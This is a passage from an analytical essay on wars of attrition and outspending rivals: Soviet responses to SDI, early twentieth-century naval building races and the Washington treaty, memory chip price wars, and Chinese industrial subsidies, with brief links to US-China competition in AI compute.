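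This comparison overstates the savings from the asymmetric response, because SK-1000 included many space projects unrelated to missile defense. It also leaves out the cost of improving the missiles. In a shorter article, Podvig (2013) says that countermeasures in general would have cost no more than 5% of the Soviet version of SDI, but the estimate he cites in the longer study covers only Kontseptsiya-R. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the asymmetric response would still have been far cheaper than building a Soviet missile defense. Most of it used proven technology, and the Soviet Union could delay much of the spending. Its next generation of missiles was not due until the mid-1990s, so engineers could have added the new features then if the United States had built a missile defense.

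The Soviet Union at first responded to the Strategic Defense Initiative with a similar effort of its own, as a strategy of exhaustion requires, but largely because its own industry lobbied for it. After about two years, scientists' doubts, diplomacy and cheaper alternatives undercut the effort. A country using this strategy has to exhaust its rival before the rival finds a cheaper answer, and anyone hoping to exhaust China with compute runs the risk that China will find one first.

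Some Soviet officials thought the costs would fall on the United States. Oleg Baklanov, who ran the Soviet space industry, said in 1999 that an American shield would have required "enormous and ultimately worthless expenditures". Yonas thinks Baklanov wanted the United States to waste its money while Soviet engineers worked on countermeasures.

None of this made the cheap answer inevitable. Hoffman thinks that building its own version of SDI might have bankrupted the Soviet Union, and he credits Gorbachev with refusing to try. Gorbachev also turned down a proposal to put 38 warheads on each of the largest Soviet missiles instead of ten. A leader who depended more on the defense ministries might have approved both.

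### From Geneva to the missile treaty

The Soviet Union walked out of arms control talks in November 1983, when the Pershing II missiles began to arrive in Europe, and agreed a year later to return. Some writers credit SDI for this decision. Podvig disagrees, because Soviet planners did not specifically take SDI into account until about 1985 and Moscow's main negotiating positions had not changed.

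By the time Gorbachev and Reagan met in Geneva in November 1985, SDI was at the center of their argument. Money was only one of Gorbachev's worries. *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) shows that Soviet officials feared lasers in orbit that could hit targets on the ground almost without warning. American physicists who studied the idea for the State Department found it technically possible but much less effective than nuclear weapons. Reagan promised that he had no such intention, but Gorbachev had already told him in a letter that neither side could rely on such promises.

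Soviet officials prepared background papers for the next summit, at Reykjavik in October 1986, which Holloway published in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*. The officials estimated that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based defenses. They wanted both sides to stay in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defenses, because this would delay the Americans and give Moscow time to do similar work and develop countermeasures. Gorbachev told the Politburo that without a deal the country would be drawn into "an arms race that is beyond our strength" and would lose it.

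At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered to halve the long-range arsenals and remove all medium-range missiles from Europe if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. The two men also discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. Reagan would not accept the limit on testing. "It's laboratory or goodbye", Gorbachev said, and they went home without an agreement.

Two days later Gorbachev sounded much more confident. In the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU*, he says the Americans are wrong to believe they could "exhaust us economically via arms race", and that the defense budget should stay as it is. So he thought the United States was trying attrition, whether or not it was. Neither statement is a neutral estimate, because before the summit he was asking colleagues to accept concessions, and afterward he was explaining why he had come back with nothing.

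He also told the meeting that an agreement would have helped the Soviet economy to develop, "and this is the main thing". This is hard to reconcile with Podvig's claim that the cost of the arms race ranked very low among the leadership's concerns at the time. Podvig relies mainly on the papers of an official who dealt with the defense industry, which may reflect the industry's discussions more than Gorbachev's worries.

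In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that Reagan limit SDI before they could agree on medium-range missiles. Podvig says the countermeasure programs gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce arms. But the leadership did not review those programs until July, so they can explain only part of the February decision. Notes in the National Security Archive suggest a more political motive. Gorbachev told the Politburo that separating the issues would impress public opinion abroad, and his colleague Yegor Ligachev said it would not weaken Soviet defenses.

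Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on December 8, 1987. It eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other. Moscow made most of the concessions. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), it even agreed to destroy its newly deployed SS-23 missiles, although the Soviet military said their range was too short for the treaty to cover.

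In an interview with The Moscow Times (2012), Gorbachev said he had wanted the treaty because the Pershing II missiles could reach Moscow in five minutes and were "like holding a gun to our head". By eliminating those missiles, the treaty also removed much of the need for one of his own expensive programs, the Moscow missile defense in D-20, which was supposed to stop up to 35 of them. When Reagan told him in Washington that the United States still meant to deploy SDI, Gorbachev replied, "I think you're wasting money."

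### Whether it ended the Cold War

Lazzari sorts historians into three schools. The first holds that SDI was a main cause of the Soviet retreat, either because Moscow exhausted itself trying to match it or because Gorbachev saw that he could not afford to try. Podvig's evidence rules out exhaustion. The second explanation is closer to discouragement and has better support, including Gorbachev's warning before Reykjavik, the admission that Soviet research was behind, and the one-sided concessions of 1987. But the Pershing missiles explain many of those concessions at least as well, and Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI at a time when his scientists were less afraid of it.

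The second school, which includes Podvig and Yonas, holds that SDI delayed the end of the Cold War. SDI helped Soviet hard-liners argue for more weapons, and the Reykjavik summit broke up over it. Podvig thinks Gorbachev wanted American limits on SDI partly to restrain his own defense industry. The delay was only 14 months for medium-range missiles, and the final treaty went further than the Reykjavik terms, which would have let Moscow keep 100 of them in Asia. The delay was more serious for long-range weapons. Soviet negotiators kept linking those talks to SDI until 1989, and the two countries did not sign a treaty until 1991. Nobody knows whether a Reykjavik deal would have survived opposition in Washington and Moscow.

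Lazzari belongs to the third school, which sees SDI as a helpful but secondary factor. He thinks Gorbachev would probably have sought a way out of the Cold War without SDI, because the Soviet economy was in trouble and he needed calmer relations with the West to reform it. Vladimir Lukin, who chaired the Soviet legislature's foreign relations committee, said the American defense effort, SDI included, "accelerated our catastrophe by about five years". Lukin's estimate is a guess, and "secondary factor" is so vague that it is hard to disprove. Lazzari also treats the 1987 treaty as the end of the Cold War, which gives arms control a larger role than it would have if the end were dated to the revolutions of 1989.

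His view still fits the documents best, because it allows for Gorbachev's fear of a new arms race without assuming that the Soviet Union spent itself into ruin. Any discouragement SDI caused was limited. Soviet engineers kept designing missiles to get past a shield, and in 1990 they flew a gliding warhead that Russia tested again in 2004, this time in response to a newer American missile defense.

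## Two naval building races and how they ended

The effects of outspending a rival are easier to study with battleships than with missile shields, because governments published what they spent on battleships and anyone could count the ships. Twice in the early twentieth century, one country showed that it could build more battleships than its rivals. In the first race, Germany fell behind Britain, and the two never agreed on limits. In the second, the United States, Britain and Japan signed a treaty and scrapped half-built ships.

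### Britain outbuilds Germany

According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Germany's naval secretary, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, dangerous enough in the North Sea to make the British accept Germany as an equal. He was not trying to exhaust Britain. In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so powerful that older ones counted for much less, and Germany began building dreadnoughts too. The German navy laws of 1906 and 1908 raised planned naval spending for 1908 to 1917 from £11.3 million a year to £20.4 million, according to Hansard (1911), the record of the British Parliament.

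The table below shows how many dreadnoughts each government ordered in each budget year, including battle cruisers, which were faster and had thinner armor. The ship counts come from Hansard's *Dreadnought Type Ships* and leave out two that New Zealand and Australia paid for. The spending figures come from Hansard's *German Naval Expenditure* and Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*.

| Budget year | British dreadnoughts | German dreadnoughts | British naval spending (£ million) | German naval spending (£ million) |
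|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 | 31.3 | 14.2 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 | 32.2 | 16.5 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 | 35.7 | 19.7 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 | 40.4 | 21.2 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 | 44.4 | 22.0 |

The jump to eight British ships followed a false alarm. In the autumn of 1908, German officials promised shipbuilders two of the next year's ships early, and the British suspected that Germany was secretly speeding up its program. Ministers warned Parliament in March 1909 that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Britain ordered four ships in 1909 and four more in January 1910. By the end of March 1912, Germany had completed nine dreadnoughts.

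The spending totals overstate Britain's effort, because the British navy paid volunteers and pensioners out of its own budget. Winston Churchill, who ran the navy from 1911, gave Parliament a fairer comparison for 1911–12, with Britain at £36¼ million and Germany at £21½ million (Hansard, 1912). The gap in spending on new ships was narrower still. From 1908–09 through 1910–11, Britain spent £34.5 million on them, 18% more than Germany's £29.4 million.

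Britain also got more for its money. *The Surface Fleets of World War I* (Brown, 1989) puts the cost of the British battleship Colossus at £1.7 million and that of the German Ostfriesland at £2.3 million, although the two navies' accounts aren't exactly comparable.

### How each side paid

In the People's Budget of 1909, the British finance minister, David Lloyd George, proposed higher taxes on the rich to pay for both old-age pensions and battleships. The House of Lords rejected the budget, and the government went through an election and a constitutional crisis to pass it. Germans could see that Britain would raise the money even when doing so was politically difficult.

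Germany's federal government, the Reich, had to pay for the army and navy without an income tax, which belonged to the states. *The agony of central power* (Hefeker, 2001) explains that it relied on borrowing, tariffs, and taxes on goods such as beer, sugar and tobacco. The left opposed taxes on consumption, conservatives opposed taxes on wealth, and the states opposed anything that would make the Reich independent of them. In 1909 the Conservatives and the Catholic Centre party blocked an inheritance tax, and Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow resigned. Investors noticed the deadlock and charged the Reich more interest than they charged Britain or France, and after 1900 more than they charged Italy.

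Brown concludes that Germany built all the big ships it could afford, and that it was also limited by how fast the Krupp works could make heavy guns. He is probably right if "afford" means what the Reichstag would vote for, but the German economy could have supported much more. Defense took 53% of the Reich's spending in 1911–13, and the Reich spent about 6% of national output, so defense took only about 3% of output. Most Western estimates of the Soviet share in 1980 are at least four times as high. By Brown's figures, Germany's industrial production had also caught up with Britain's by 1914.

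The parties could also agree on new taxes when they wanted to. Even without the inheritance tax, the package that passed in 1909 was worth £25 million, according to the Evening Post's *German Finance* (1909). That was more than the navy's whole budget that year. In 1913 the Reichstag approved a special defense levy and a tax on increases in wealth. Mental Floss reports that the combined army and navy budgets rose 35% that year, to 2.4 billion marks, an increase of roughly £30 million. Almost none of the increase can have gone to the navy, because its estimates for 1914–15 were £23.4 million in Hansard (1914), only £1.4 million more than three years before.

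Germany turned back to its army mainly because of Russia, which was recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905 and had an alliance with France. A larger battle fleet would not have helped much in a land war against either country. Critics inside and outside the German government had also argued that Britain had more money for ships and that the race was turning Britain into an enemy.

Germany changed its priorities, and discouragement made the change easier. It does not seem to have been exhausted, since it could raise its military spending by a third in one year. The German navy did not give up either. Orders fell to two ships in 1912–13, but the 1908 law had set the rate of four a year for only four years. Hansard records Churchill telling Parliament in February 1914 that German construction had not slowed and that a new law in 1912 had added three battleships. Russia's recovery might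 have pulled German money toward the army even if Britain had built fewer ships.

Britain won the race, with 45 dreadnoughts built or under construction by 1914 to Germany's 26, but Brown points out that building them left few resources for minesweeping or for protecting merchant ships. In the war that followed, German submarines threatened Britain's food supply far more than German battleships did. The submarines were an effective asymmetric response, though Tirpitz had spent most of his money on battleships.

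### Why the Haldane talks failed

In February 1912 the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to look for a naval deal. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted better relations with Britain and money for the army. The British cabinet wanted to hold down the cost of keeping its navy ahead of Germany's.

Britain and Germany had similar targets for the relative size of their fleets. Britain had settled on a navy 60% larger than Germany's, and Tirpitz had wanted two-thirds of Britain's strength. With 45 British dreadnoughts, Britain's standard allowed Germany 28, two fewer than Tirpitz's target required. The two governments could have settled that difference if they had wanted an agreement badly enough.

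Britain and Germany could not agree on what Germany should get for slowing its naval building. Germany asked Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, which would have meant abandoning France. Britain could keep its lead without promising anything. To preserve its 60% margin against the three battleships in the 1912 law, it needed about five more of its own. These would cost £2 million to £4 million each, or £10 million to £20 million over several years, when the navy already cost £45 million a year. Tirpitz also had enough influence to veto any deal Bethmann Hollweg might make. According to 1914-1918-online, the talks never had a chance.

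Churchill then proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which no country would start building a battleship. The International Churchill Society (2015) counts three public offers before the war. The Spectator (March 1913) reported his view that Britain was perhaps best able to bear the strain and was appealing "not from weakness, but from strength".

He had to say so because of an objection from one member of Parliament, recorded in Hansard (1913). The member said that in any struggle "he who first cries 'Halt!' is first feeling the effect", and that the other side will redouble its efforts. In a war of attrition, offering a truce can look like a sign of running out of money. A holiday would also have frozen Britain's lead, so Germany had little reason to accept even if it believed him.

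### The American program

In August 1916 the U.S. Congress voted to build ten battleships and six battle cruisers as part of President Woodrow Wilson's plan for "incomparably, the greatest Navy in the world". The Senate passed its version by 71 votes to 8. Shipyards turned to smaller ships when the United States entered World War I, and much of the work on the big ships was done after the war. In 1919 Wilson asked for more than 50 additional first-line vessels. By the U.S. Navy's account, the American fleet would then have surpassed the British one.

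Wilson used the ships partly as a threat. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains that he insisted on building as long as the United States stayed out of the League of Nations, the new body meant to make disarmament possible. Japan planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, followed by ships with 18-inch guns. Britain, which had started almost no big ships since 1916, designed four enormous battle cruisers.

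Britain had large war debts, many of them to the United States, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its government's budget on its navy. The United States had the money to outbuild both, but its national debt had risen from about $1 billion to about $25 billion during the war, a recession began in 1920, and the German fleet was gone. Congress did not adopt Wilson's 1919 plan, and many members were reluctant even to finish the ships in the 1916 program. Senator William Borah introduced a resolution calling for a disarmament conference with Britain and Japan, and it passed in May 1921, according to EBSCO. Warren Harding, the new president, had supported finishing the 1916 program during his campaign and first hundred days in office, but he now saw that arms limits were popular.

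### Five, five and three

The conference opened in Washington on November 12, 1921. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised the delegates by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battle cruisers, 15 of them still under construction. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped as well.

The five main naval powers signed a treaty on February 6, 1922. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan to 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3, and France and Italy to 175,000 tons each. The five powers also agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to limit later ones to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Two days after the signing, the U.S. Navy struck from its list the battleship Washington, which it had launched five months earlier. It sank the unfinished hull in target practice in 1924.

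The Japanese had asked for seven tons to every American ten because their planners believed that an attacking fleet needed a 50% advantage. A 10:7 ratio would give the American fleet a 43% advantage, and 10:6 would give it 67%. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that the government would settle for six. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted six because he expected America to get much further ahead without a treaty. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which would make it harder for their fleets to fight near Japan.

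It helped that capital ships were easy to count. Most British dreadnoughts had taken two to three years from order to completion, in well-known shipyards. The treaty had no inspections, but a country that broke it by laying down extra battleships would have given its rivals years to respond. People who propose limits on AI compute are looking for something as hard to hide as those ships.

All three countries also wanted to save money. According to The National Interest, the Japanese delegates said openly that they hoped to escape "the burden of defense that stifles our industry". Hughes's threat to keep building was also credible, because 15 American ships were already under construction. Congress might never have paid to finish them, but Britain and Japan could not count on that.

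The conference dealt with the political quarrel as well as the ships. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (Teaching American History, 1922) describes the American plan as improving conditions in the Far East first, so that war in the Pacific would seem less likely and governments could limit their fleets. A separate pact ended Britain's alliance with Japan, which Americans had feared might bring Britain into a Pacific war against them.

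### Cruisers and the end of the system

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many a country could build. Soon every major navy was building cruisers up to those limits. At the Geneva conference in 1927, the British wanted many small cruisers to guard their trade routes, while the Americans, who had fewer overseas bases, wanted large ones with a long range. The conference ended without an agreement. In London in 1930, the three main powers set limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936.

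In Japan, the London limits strengthened the Fleet Faction, a group of officers who had resented the 1922 ratio from the start. Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 undid much of the political settlement in the Far East. The American threat had also faded, because for years Congress had not paid for all the ships the treaties allowed. To offset American wealth, Japanese designers planned battleships with 18-inch guns, which they expected the Americans not to match because American ships had to fit through the Panama Canal.

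Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the 1922 treaty and walked out of a second London conference in January 1936, after the other powers refused to grant it equality. The U.S. Naval Institute cites the historian Stephen Pelz's view that the conference's failure began the naval race that led to Pearl Harbor.

### When the richer side wants to stop

In both races, the prospect of being outspent gave some people on the weaker side a reason to negotiate. That wasn't enough in 1912, because Britain could pay for its lead and preferred doing so to making the political concessions Germany wanted. In 1921 the United States, the richest country, was reluctant to spend, and it could give Japan a promise about island bases while giving up little. It also mattered who ran the navy, since Katō Tomosaburō used his authority in Japan to defend a compromise, while Tirpitz had worked to prevent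 one in Germany.

Timing may have helped in 1921, because most of America's lead over Japan was in ships still being built, which Hughes could trade away. In 1912, the ships that gave Britain its lead over Germany were already afloat, so Germany was offering to accept a lead that Britain already had.

A side that expects to lose a building race can also decide to fight before it falls further behind. Hefeker cites the historian Niall Ferguson's argument that German leaders went to war in 1914 partly because they thought they could not win the land arms race against their neighbors. According to 1914-1918-online, the naval race did not cause the decision for war, but losing it added to the panic in Berlin. In 1940 Congress voted to expand the U.S. Navy by about 70%. Japanese planners expected their fleet to drop from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to 30% by 1944, and some used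 the forecast to argue for attacking soon. Both wars also had many other causes.

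## Price wars in memory chips

Some makers of memory chips went bankrupt in price wars, whereas Germany and the Soviet Union fell behind in their building races without running out of money. Most of these price wars were over DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. AI data centers need a lot of DRAM, so the surviving makers now supply part of the compute that the United States and China are competing to build.

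### Why memory makers sell at a loss

*Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) explains that one company's DRAM chip is almost interchangeable with another's. Buyers can therefore choose on price. The factories are very expensive, but the materials and labor for each chip cost little. Suppose a factory costs $900 million, lasts three years and makes 100 million chips a year at $1 each in materials and labor. Its owner needs $4 a chip to break even. If the price drops to $2, the owner loses $200 million a year by running the factory and $300 million by closing it, so the owner keeps it running.

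Every other owner reasons the same way, so when demand weakens, prices collapse while output hardly changes. Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Market Access and International Competition*, describe DRAM prices falling by a factor of ten and then tripling, all within a year and a half. In their model, companies choose their capacity at the start and then sell whatever it produces.

Costs also fall with experience. Early in a chip's life, as much as 90% of output can be defective, but a practiced manufacturer can get that below 10%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992 and found that costs fell about 20% each time a company's experience doubled. Companies therefore have a reason to sell a lot early, even at low prices, to get ahead of their rivals.

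Companies also learn from each other, which reduces the larger producer's cost advantage. Irwin and Klenow estimate that a company learns about a third as much from a chip made by a rival as from one it makes itself, whether or not the rival is in the same country. If each company learned only from its own production, one that had made four million chips would have costs 36% lower than one that had made one million. When they also learn from each other, the gap is about 18%. A later study, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects after accounting for companies making several products at once.

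Experience with one generation of chips also helped little with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a sizable benefit in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from chips storing about 16,000 bits (16K) to 64K chips, five companies left and seven entered. Product cycles lasted three to five years, so a company that won one price war soon had to pay for another.

### How Japan drove out the Americans

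American companies had 70% of the world DRAM market in 1978 and 20% in 1986. Over the same years, Japan's share rose from under 30% to 75%.

Irwin attributes this mainly to what each side did in recessions. After the slump of 1974–75, American companies were cautious about building factories. When demand surged in 1977, they could not fill their orders, but Japanese newcomers could, and by 1979 the newcomers had 40% of the market for 16K chips. In the next slump, in 1981–82, the Japanese kept investing and moved on to 64K chips, taking 70% of that market by the end of 1981. From 1978 to 1985 they spent about 28% of their sales on factories and equipment, compared with 16% for the Americans.

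They could do this because their funders could wait longer for a return. NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and the others were large electronics companies that sold many other products. Many Japanese manufacturers also had close ties to a bank that owned some of their shares, and companies with such ties kept investing when cash was short. Most of their American competitors were mid-sized companies that sold only chips. Under the modern version of the long purse theory, attrition should work in this situation.

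Public money mattered less. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) put $200 million into a joint research program between 1976 and 1979, plus interest-free loans. The American industry association claimed that Japanese government help from 1976 to 1982 totaled between $507 million and $2 billion, including tax breaks. But in 1986 the American government spent ten times as much as Japan's on semiconductor research, mostly for defense.

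The worst slump came in 1985, after computer sales dipped. The price of a 64K chip fell from about $3 in early 1984 to 75 cents by mid-1985, and a 256K chip went from $31 to $3. The American producer Mostek went bankrupt, and Intel, Motorola, AMD and National Semiconductor gave up DRAM. Of the American companies that sold DRAM to others, only Texas Instruments and Micron remained.

It is hard to tell how much of this was attrition. Japanese companies had losses and layoffs too. Irwin cites a government estimate that falling demand caused three-quarters of the drop in American chip makers' revenue that year, and lost market share caused the other quarter. The strong dollar also hurt American companies, and for a time their chips were defective more often than Japanese ones. Irwin points out that prices can collapse like this without anyone intending to ruin a competitor.

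Most of the companies that quit DRAM hadn't exhausted their resources either. They concentrated on other chips, and by 1991 Intel had almost 10% of the North American semiconductor market, slightly more than Motorola and nearly twice as much as Texas Instruments. Leaving a price war for a more profitable business is a cheap asymmetric response, and it left Japanese chipmakers with a smaller prize than they might have hoped for.

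### Washington helps the winners

In June 1985 Micron accused four Japanese companies of dumping, which in trade law means selling abroad below a fair price. The Commerce Department then took the unusual step of opening its own case on newer chips. It found dumping margins averaging about 21% for 64K chips and, in a preliminary ruling, about 40% for 256K and larger chips. A 40% margin means fair value was 40% higher than the American price, so the chips were selling about 28% below fair value. The department calculated fair value from estimated production costs plus a profit of at least 8%. The one Japanese company that supplied usable profit figures for 64K chips in early 1985 had earned more than 8%, so the findings do not prove that the Japanese companies were selling at a loss.

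Japan signed the Semiconductor Agreement on September 2, 1986, to avoid the duties. The Commerce Department would set a minimum price for each Japanese company's sales in the United States, and the Japanese government would monitor export prices elsewhere. A secret letter recorded that the American industry expected foreign companies to win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years.

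The American price of a 256K chip almost doubled within weeks. Chips stayed cheap in Asia, so traders flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them into the United States. In April 1987 Reagan decided that Japan was not complying and put 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. Japanese companies then more closely followed MITI's instructions to cut production. Irwin and Klenow estimate that, for 64K and 256K chips, the agreement had about the same effect as a 25% rise in Japanese producers' costs.

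But the cost increase was profitable for Japanese companies, which made $1.2 billion on one-megabit chips in 1988 alone. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the price floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. About 90% of the producers who benefited from it were Japanese, and because it did not apply inside Japan, Japanese computer makers paid less for chips than their foreign competitors did.

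Japanese chipmakers therefore seem to have recouped at least part of their losses, though not in the way the theory of predatory pricing describes. The cigarette company in *Brooke Group* had no way to keep its competitors' prices high. In memory chips, MITI organized the cutbacks because Washington had demanded higher prices. A boom in computer sales also did much to raise prices in 1988.

High prices and profits sped up the entry of three South Korean companies, Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. None of the American companies that had quit DRAM came back, and a joint venture called U.S. Memories collapsed in 1990 when too few computer makers would commit to buying from it.

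It is doubtful that Japan as a whole gained. Baldwin and Krugman simulated the competition in 16K chips and estimated that Japan's informal barriers to imports worked like a 26% tariff. In their model, no Japanese company finds it worthwhile to enter the market without those barriers, because it needs a protected home market to build enough volume to lower its costs. Japan is still better off without the barriers because its chip buyers pay less, and Baldwin and Krugman called the policy a "Pyrrhic victory".

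They also warned that the result was preliminary. To explain why so many companies were in the market, they had to assume that those companies competed surprisingly gently. They also assumed that costs fall 28% with each doubling of output and that companies learn nothing from one another's production. Irwin and Klenow later found that learning was slower and more widely shared, which would have made a protected home market less of an advantage.

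### Qimonda and Elpida

The Japanese chip makers that won the price war of the 1980s lost the next big one. Samsung overtook them in the early 1990s, and NEC and Hitachi merged their struggling DRAM businesses in 1999 to form what became Elpida. Mitsubishi's DRAM business joined in 2003. The German chip maker Infineon spun off its memory business as Qimonda in 2006.

Memory was profitable that year, and companies in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and Germany built factories, partly because they expected Microsoft's new Windows Vista to increase demand for memory. Demand fell short of their expectations, and then the financial crisis hit. The price of a common 512-megabit chip fell from almost $7 to about 50 cents by early 2009, in a price war that South Koreans called a game of chicken.

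Samsung's chip division lost about 1.2 trillion won, a little under $1 billion, in the two quarters from October 2008 to March 2009. Hynix, the successor to Hyundai's chip business, had an operating loss of about 2 trillion won in 2008, and Elpida lost 179 billion yen in the year to March 2009. Samsung could draw on profits from phones and televisions and had some of the lowest production costs in the industry, so it kept investing.

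Qimonda failed first. In December 2008 the state of Saxony, Infineon and a Portuguese bank put together a €325 million rescue, but Qimonda soon needed more money and filed for insolvency on January 23, 2009. Elpida survived that year with 30 billion yen of public capital and new bank loans, but prices fell again in 2011, and a strong yen made its chips more expensive abroad. Elpida filed for bankruptcy protection on February 27, 2012, with debts of 448 billion yen. Micron bought it the next year for about 200 billion yen.

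This is much closer to true exhaustion than anything in the arms races. Both companies kept matching their rivals until they could no longer pay. They had few other businesses to fall back on, and their governments helped them but would not do so indefinitely. Hynix might also have run out of money in 2001–02 if its creditors, including state-owned banks, had not rescued it. American officials considered that rescue a government subsidy and put a 44% duty on Hynix's chips in 2003.

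The survivors appear to have passed the recoupment test. Samsung and Hynix together had about half of the DRAM market in 2007. By 2014 Samsung had about 40%, SK Hynix (formerly Hynix) had a little over a quarter, and those two and Micron together had more than 90%. SK Hynix made an operating profit of about 3.4 trillion won in 2013. With interest at 10% a year, its 2008 loss would have grown to 3.2 trillion won by then, so that year's profit was roughly enough to cover it.

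Part of that profit would have come anyway. Smartphones and data centers were using more memory, and a fire at an SK Hynix factory in China in September 2013 pushed up prices. Micron also kept Elpida's factories running, so the bankruptcy removed a seller but little capacity. Still, with three large sellers instead of five, each could be more confident that the others would not flood the market. In 2018 SK Hynix made almost 21 trillion won, far more than any estimate of what it had lost in the price wars.

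Samsung had the lowest costs and the most cash, which gave it good reasons to keep building during a slump whether or not its rivals survived, so none of this shows that it set out to bankrupt anyone.

### Building to keep others out

A company might avoid a price war by building so much capacity that rivals never start one. The usual example is DuPont and titanium dioxide, a white pigment for paint, paper and plastic. In the early 1970s DuPont had more than a third of the North American market and began building a plant twice the normal size to discourage its competitors from expanding.

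DuPont's first advantage was that only it could use a process that made pigment from cheap, low-grade ore, according to *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry*, a set of lecture slides. According to Rosenbaum, in *Entry Prevention Through Strategic Capacity Expansion And Pricing*, this cost advantage would have let DuPont set a price low enough to stop its rivals from expanding. Its second advantage was that demand responded little to price. The slides put the elasticity of demand in the 1970s at -0.3, so a 10% price cut raised sales by only about 3%. One big plant could therefore meet most of the market's growth, leaving too little demand for a second.

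The Federal Trade Commission accused DuPont of trying to monopolize the market. Washington Monthly's *Stuck on Baltic Place* (1979) mocked the case for treating DuPont's plan to cut its price, still make a profit and build more factories as sinister. The commission dismissed the complaint in 1980. DuPont deterred its rivals to some extent, but largely because it could make the pigment more cheaply.

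The strategy seems to be rare. In a sample of 38 chemical products, established companies hardly ever built spare capacity to keep others out, and were more likely to react after someone had entered. Lieberman (1987), in *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries*, found that established companies in concentrated industries invested faster after a newcomer arrived but held back when another established company expanded. A large lead in experience didn't stop newcomers from entering chemical markets, though it made them less likely to survive.

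Memory is a harder market to close off than titanium dioxide. Baldwin and Krugman use an estimate that a 10% fall in the price of memory raises sales by about 18%. Customers soon find a use for cheap chips, so a company doesn't have spare capacity for long.

### When a government pays the losses

Saxony and Japan each stopped backing a memory maker after a few hundred million dollars, but China has been more persistent. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM, was founded in 2016 with money from the city of Hefei and later received money from China's national chip fund. Yangtze Memory (YMTC) makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off.

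In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the equipment needed to make advanced memory in China, and that December it put YMTC on a trade blacklist. Within months, China's national chip fund and other state investors had invested billions of dollars in the company. CXMT lost about 32 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) from 2022 through 2024 and kept adding capacity.

Those years included a severe slump. In 2023, Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion won and SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion, together about seven times as much as CXMT lost that year. They cut production to raise prices and weren't trying to bankrupt CXMT, but their losses illustrate John McGee's objection to predatory pricing, that low prices cost large companies far more than a small one. A lender might still have lost patience with CXMT, but the company's owners wanted China to have its own memory industry, so they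 learned little from several years of losses about whether to continue.

Then prices soared as AI data centers bought up memory chips. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan, seven times as much as a year earlier, with a gross margin of 89.5%. That is about 106 billion yuan of gross profit in three months, more than three times its losses from 2022 through 2024. Gross profit doesn't subtract research or interest costs, but CXMT can now clearly pay for much of its own expansion. It can also raise private money. *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier* (Chen, 2026) reports that the stock market valued the company at $545 billion in early August, just after its shares began trading.

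CXMT is still much smaller than its rivals. In the third quarter it had 9% of DRAM revenue, up from 5% a year before, while Samsung had 38%, SK Hynix 29% and Micron 21%. TechNode's *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM market in Q2* (2026) put its second-quarter share at 10%, although an earlier count had put it at 7%. Most of CXMT's revenue growth came from the boom, in which the whole market's revenue grew almost fivefold in a year while the number of bits shipped rose by only about 4%. Counterpoint, the research firm behind the third-quarter figures, thinks CXMT could lose share as its competitors sell more high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI chips.

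American officials have had more success by cutting off a company's supplies. In October 2018 they blocked American sales to Fujian Jinhua, another state-backed Chinese DRAM maker, which depended on American equipment and engineers. Within months it had to halt its plans for mass production, even though it still had government funding.

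## Chinese subsidies for solar panels and ships

Before China backed its memory chip makers, it subsidized solar panels and merchant ships in much the same way. In both industries, public money helped Chinese companies expand until prices collapsed. Many foreign solar manufacturers closed, while foreign shipyards lost orders but mostly survived. Economists' estimates of what the two policies cost and what China got in return indicate how expensive it is to beat foreign rivals this way.

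### How cities built a solar industry

Nahm (2023) argues in *How Solar Developed from the Bottom-Up in China* that local officials, rather than planners in Beijing, built up China's solar industry. In the 2000s, entrepreneurs returning from abroad started most of the companies, and they exported more than 90% of what they made. State-owned banks lent them money for factories, often with guarantees from local governments. Local officials had a personal interest in these loans because local growth and jobs helped them win promotion.

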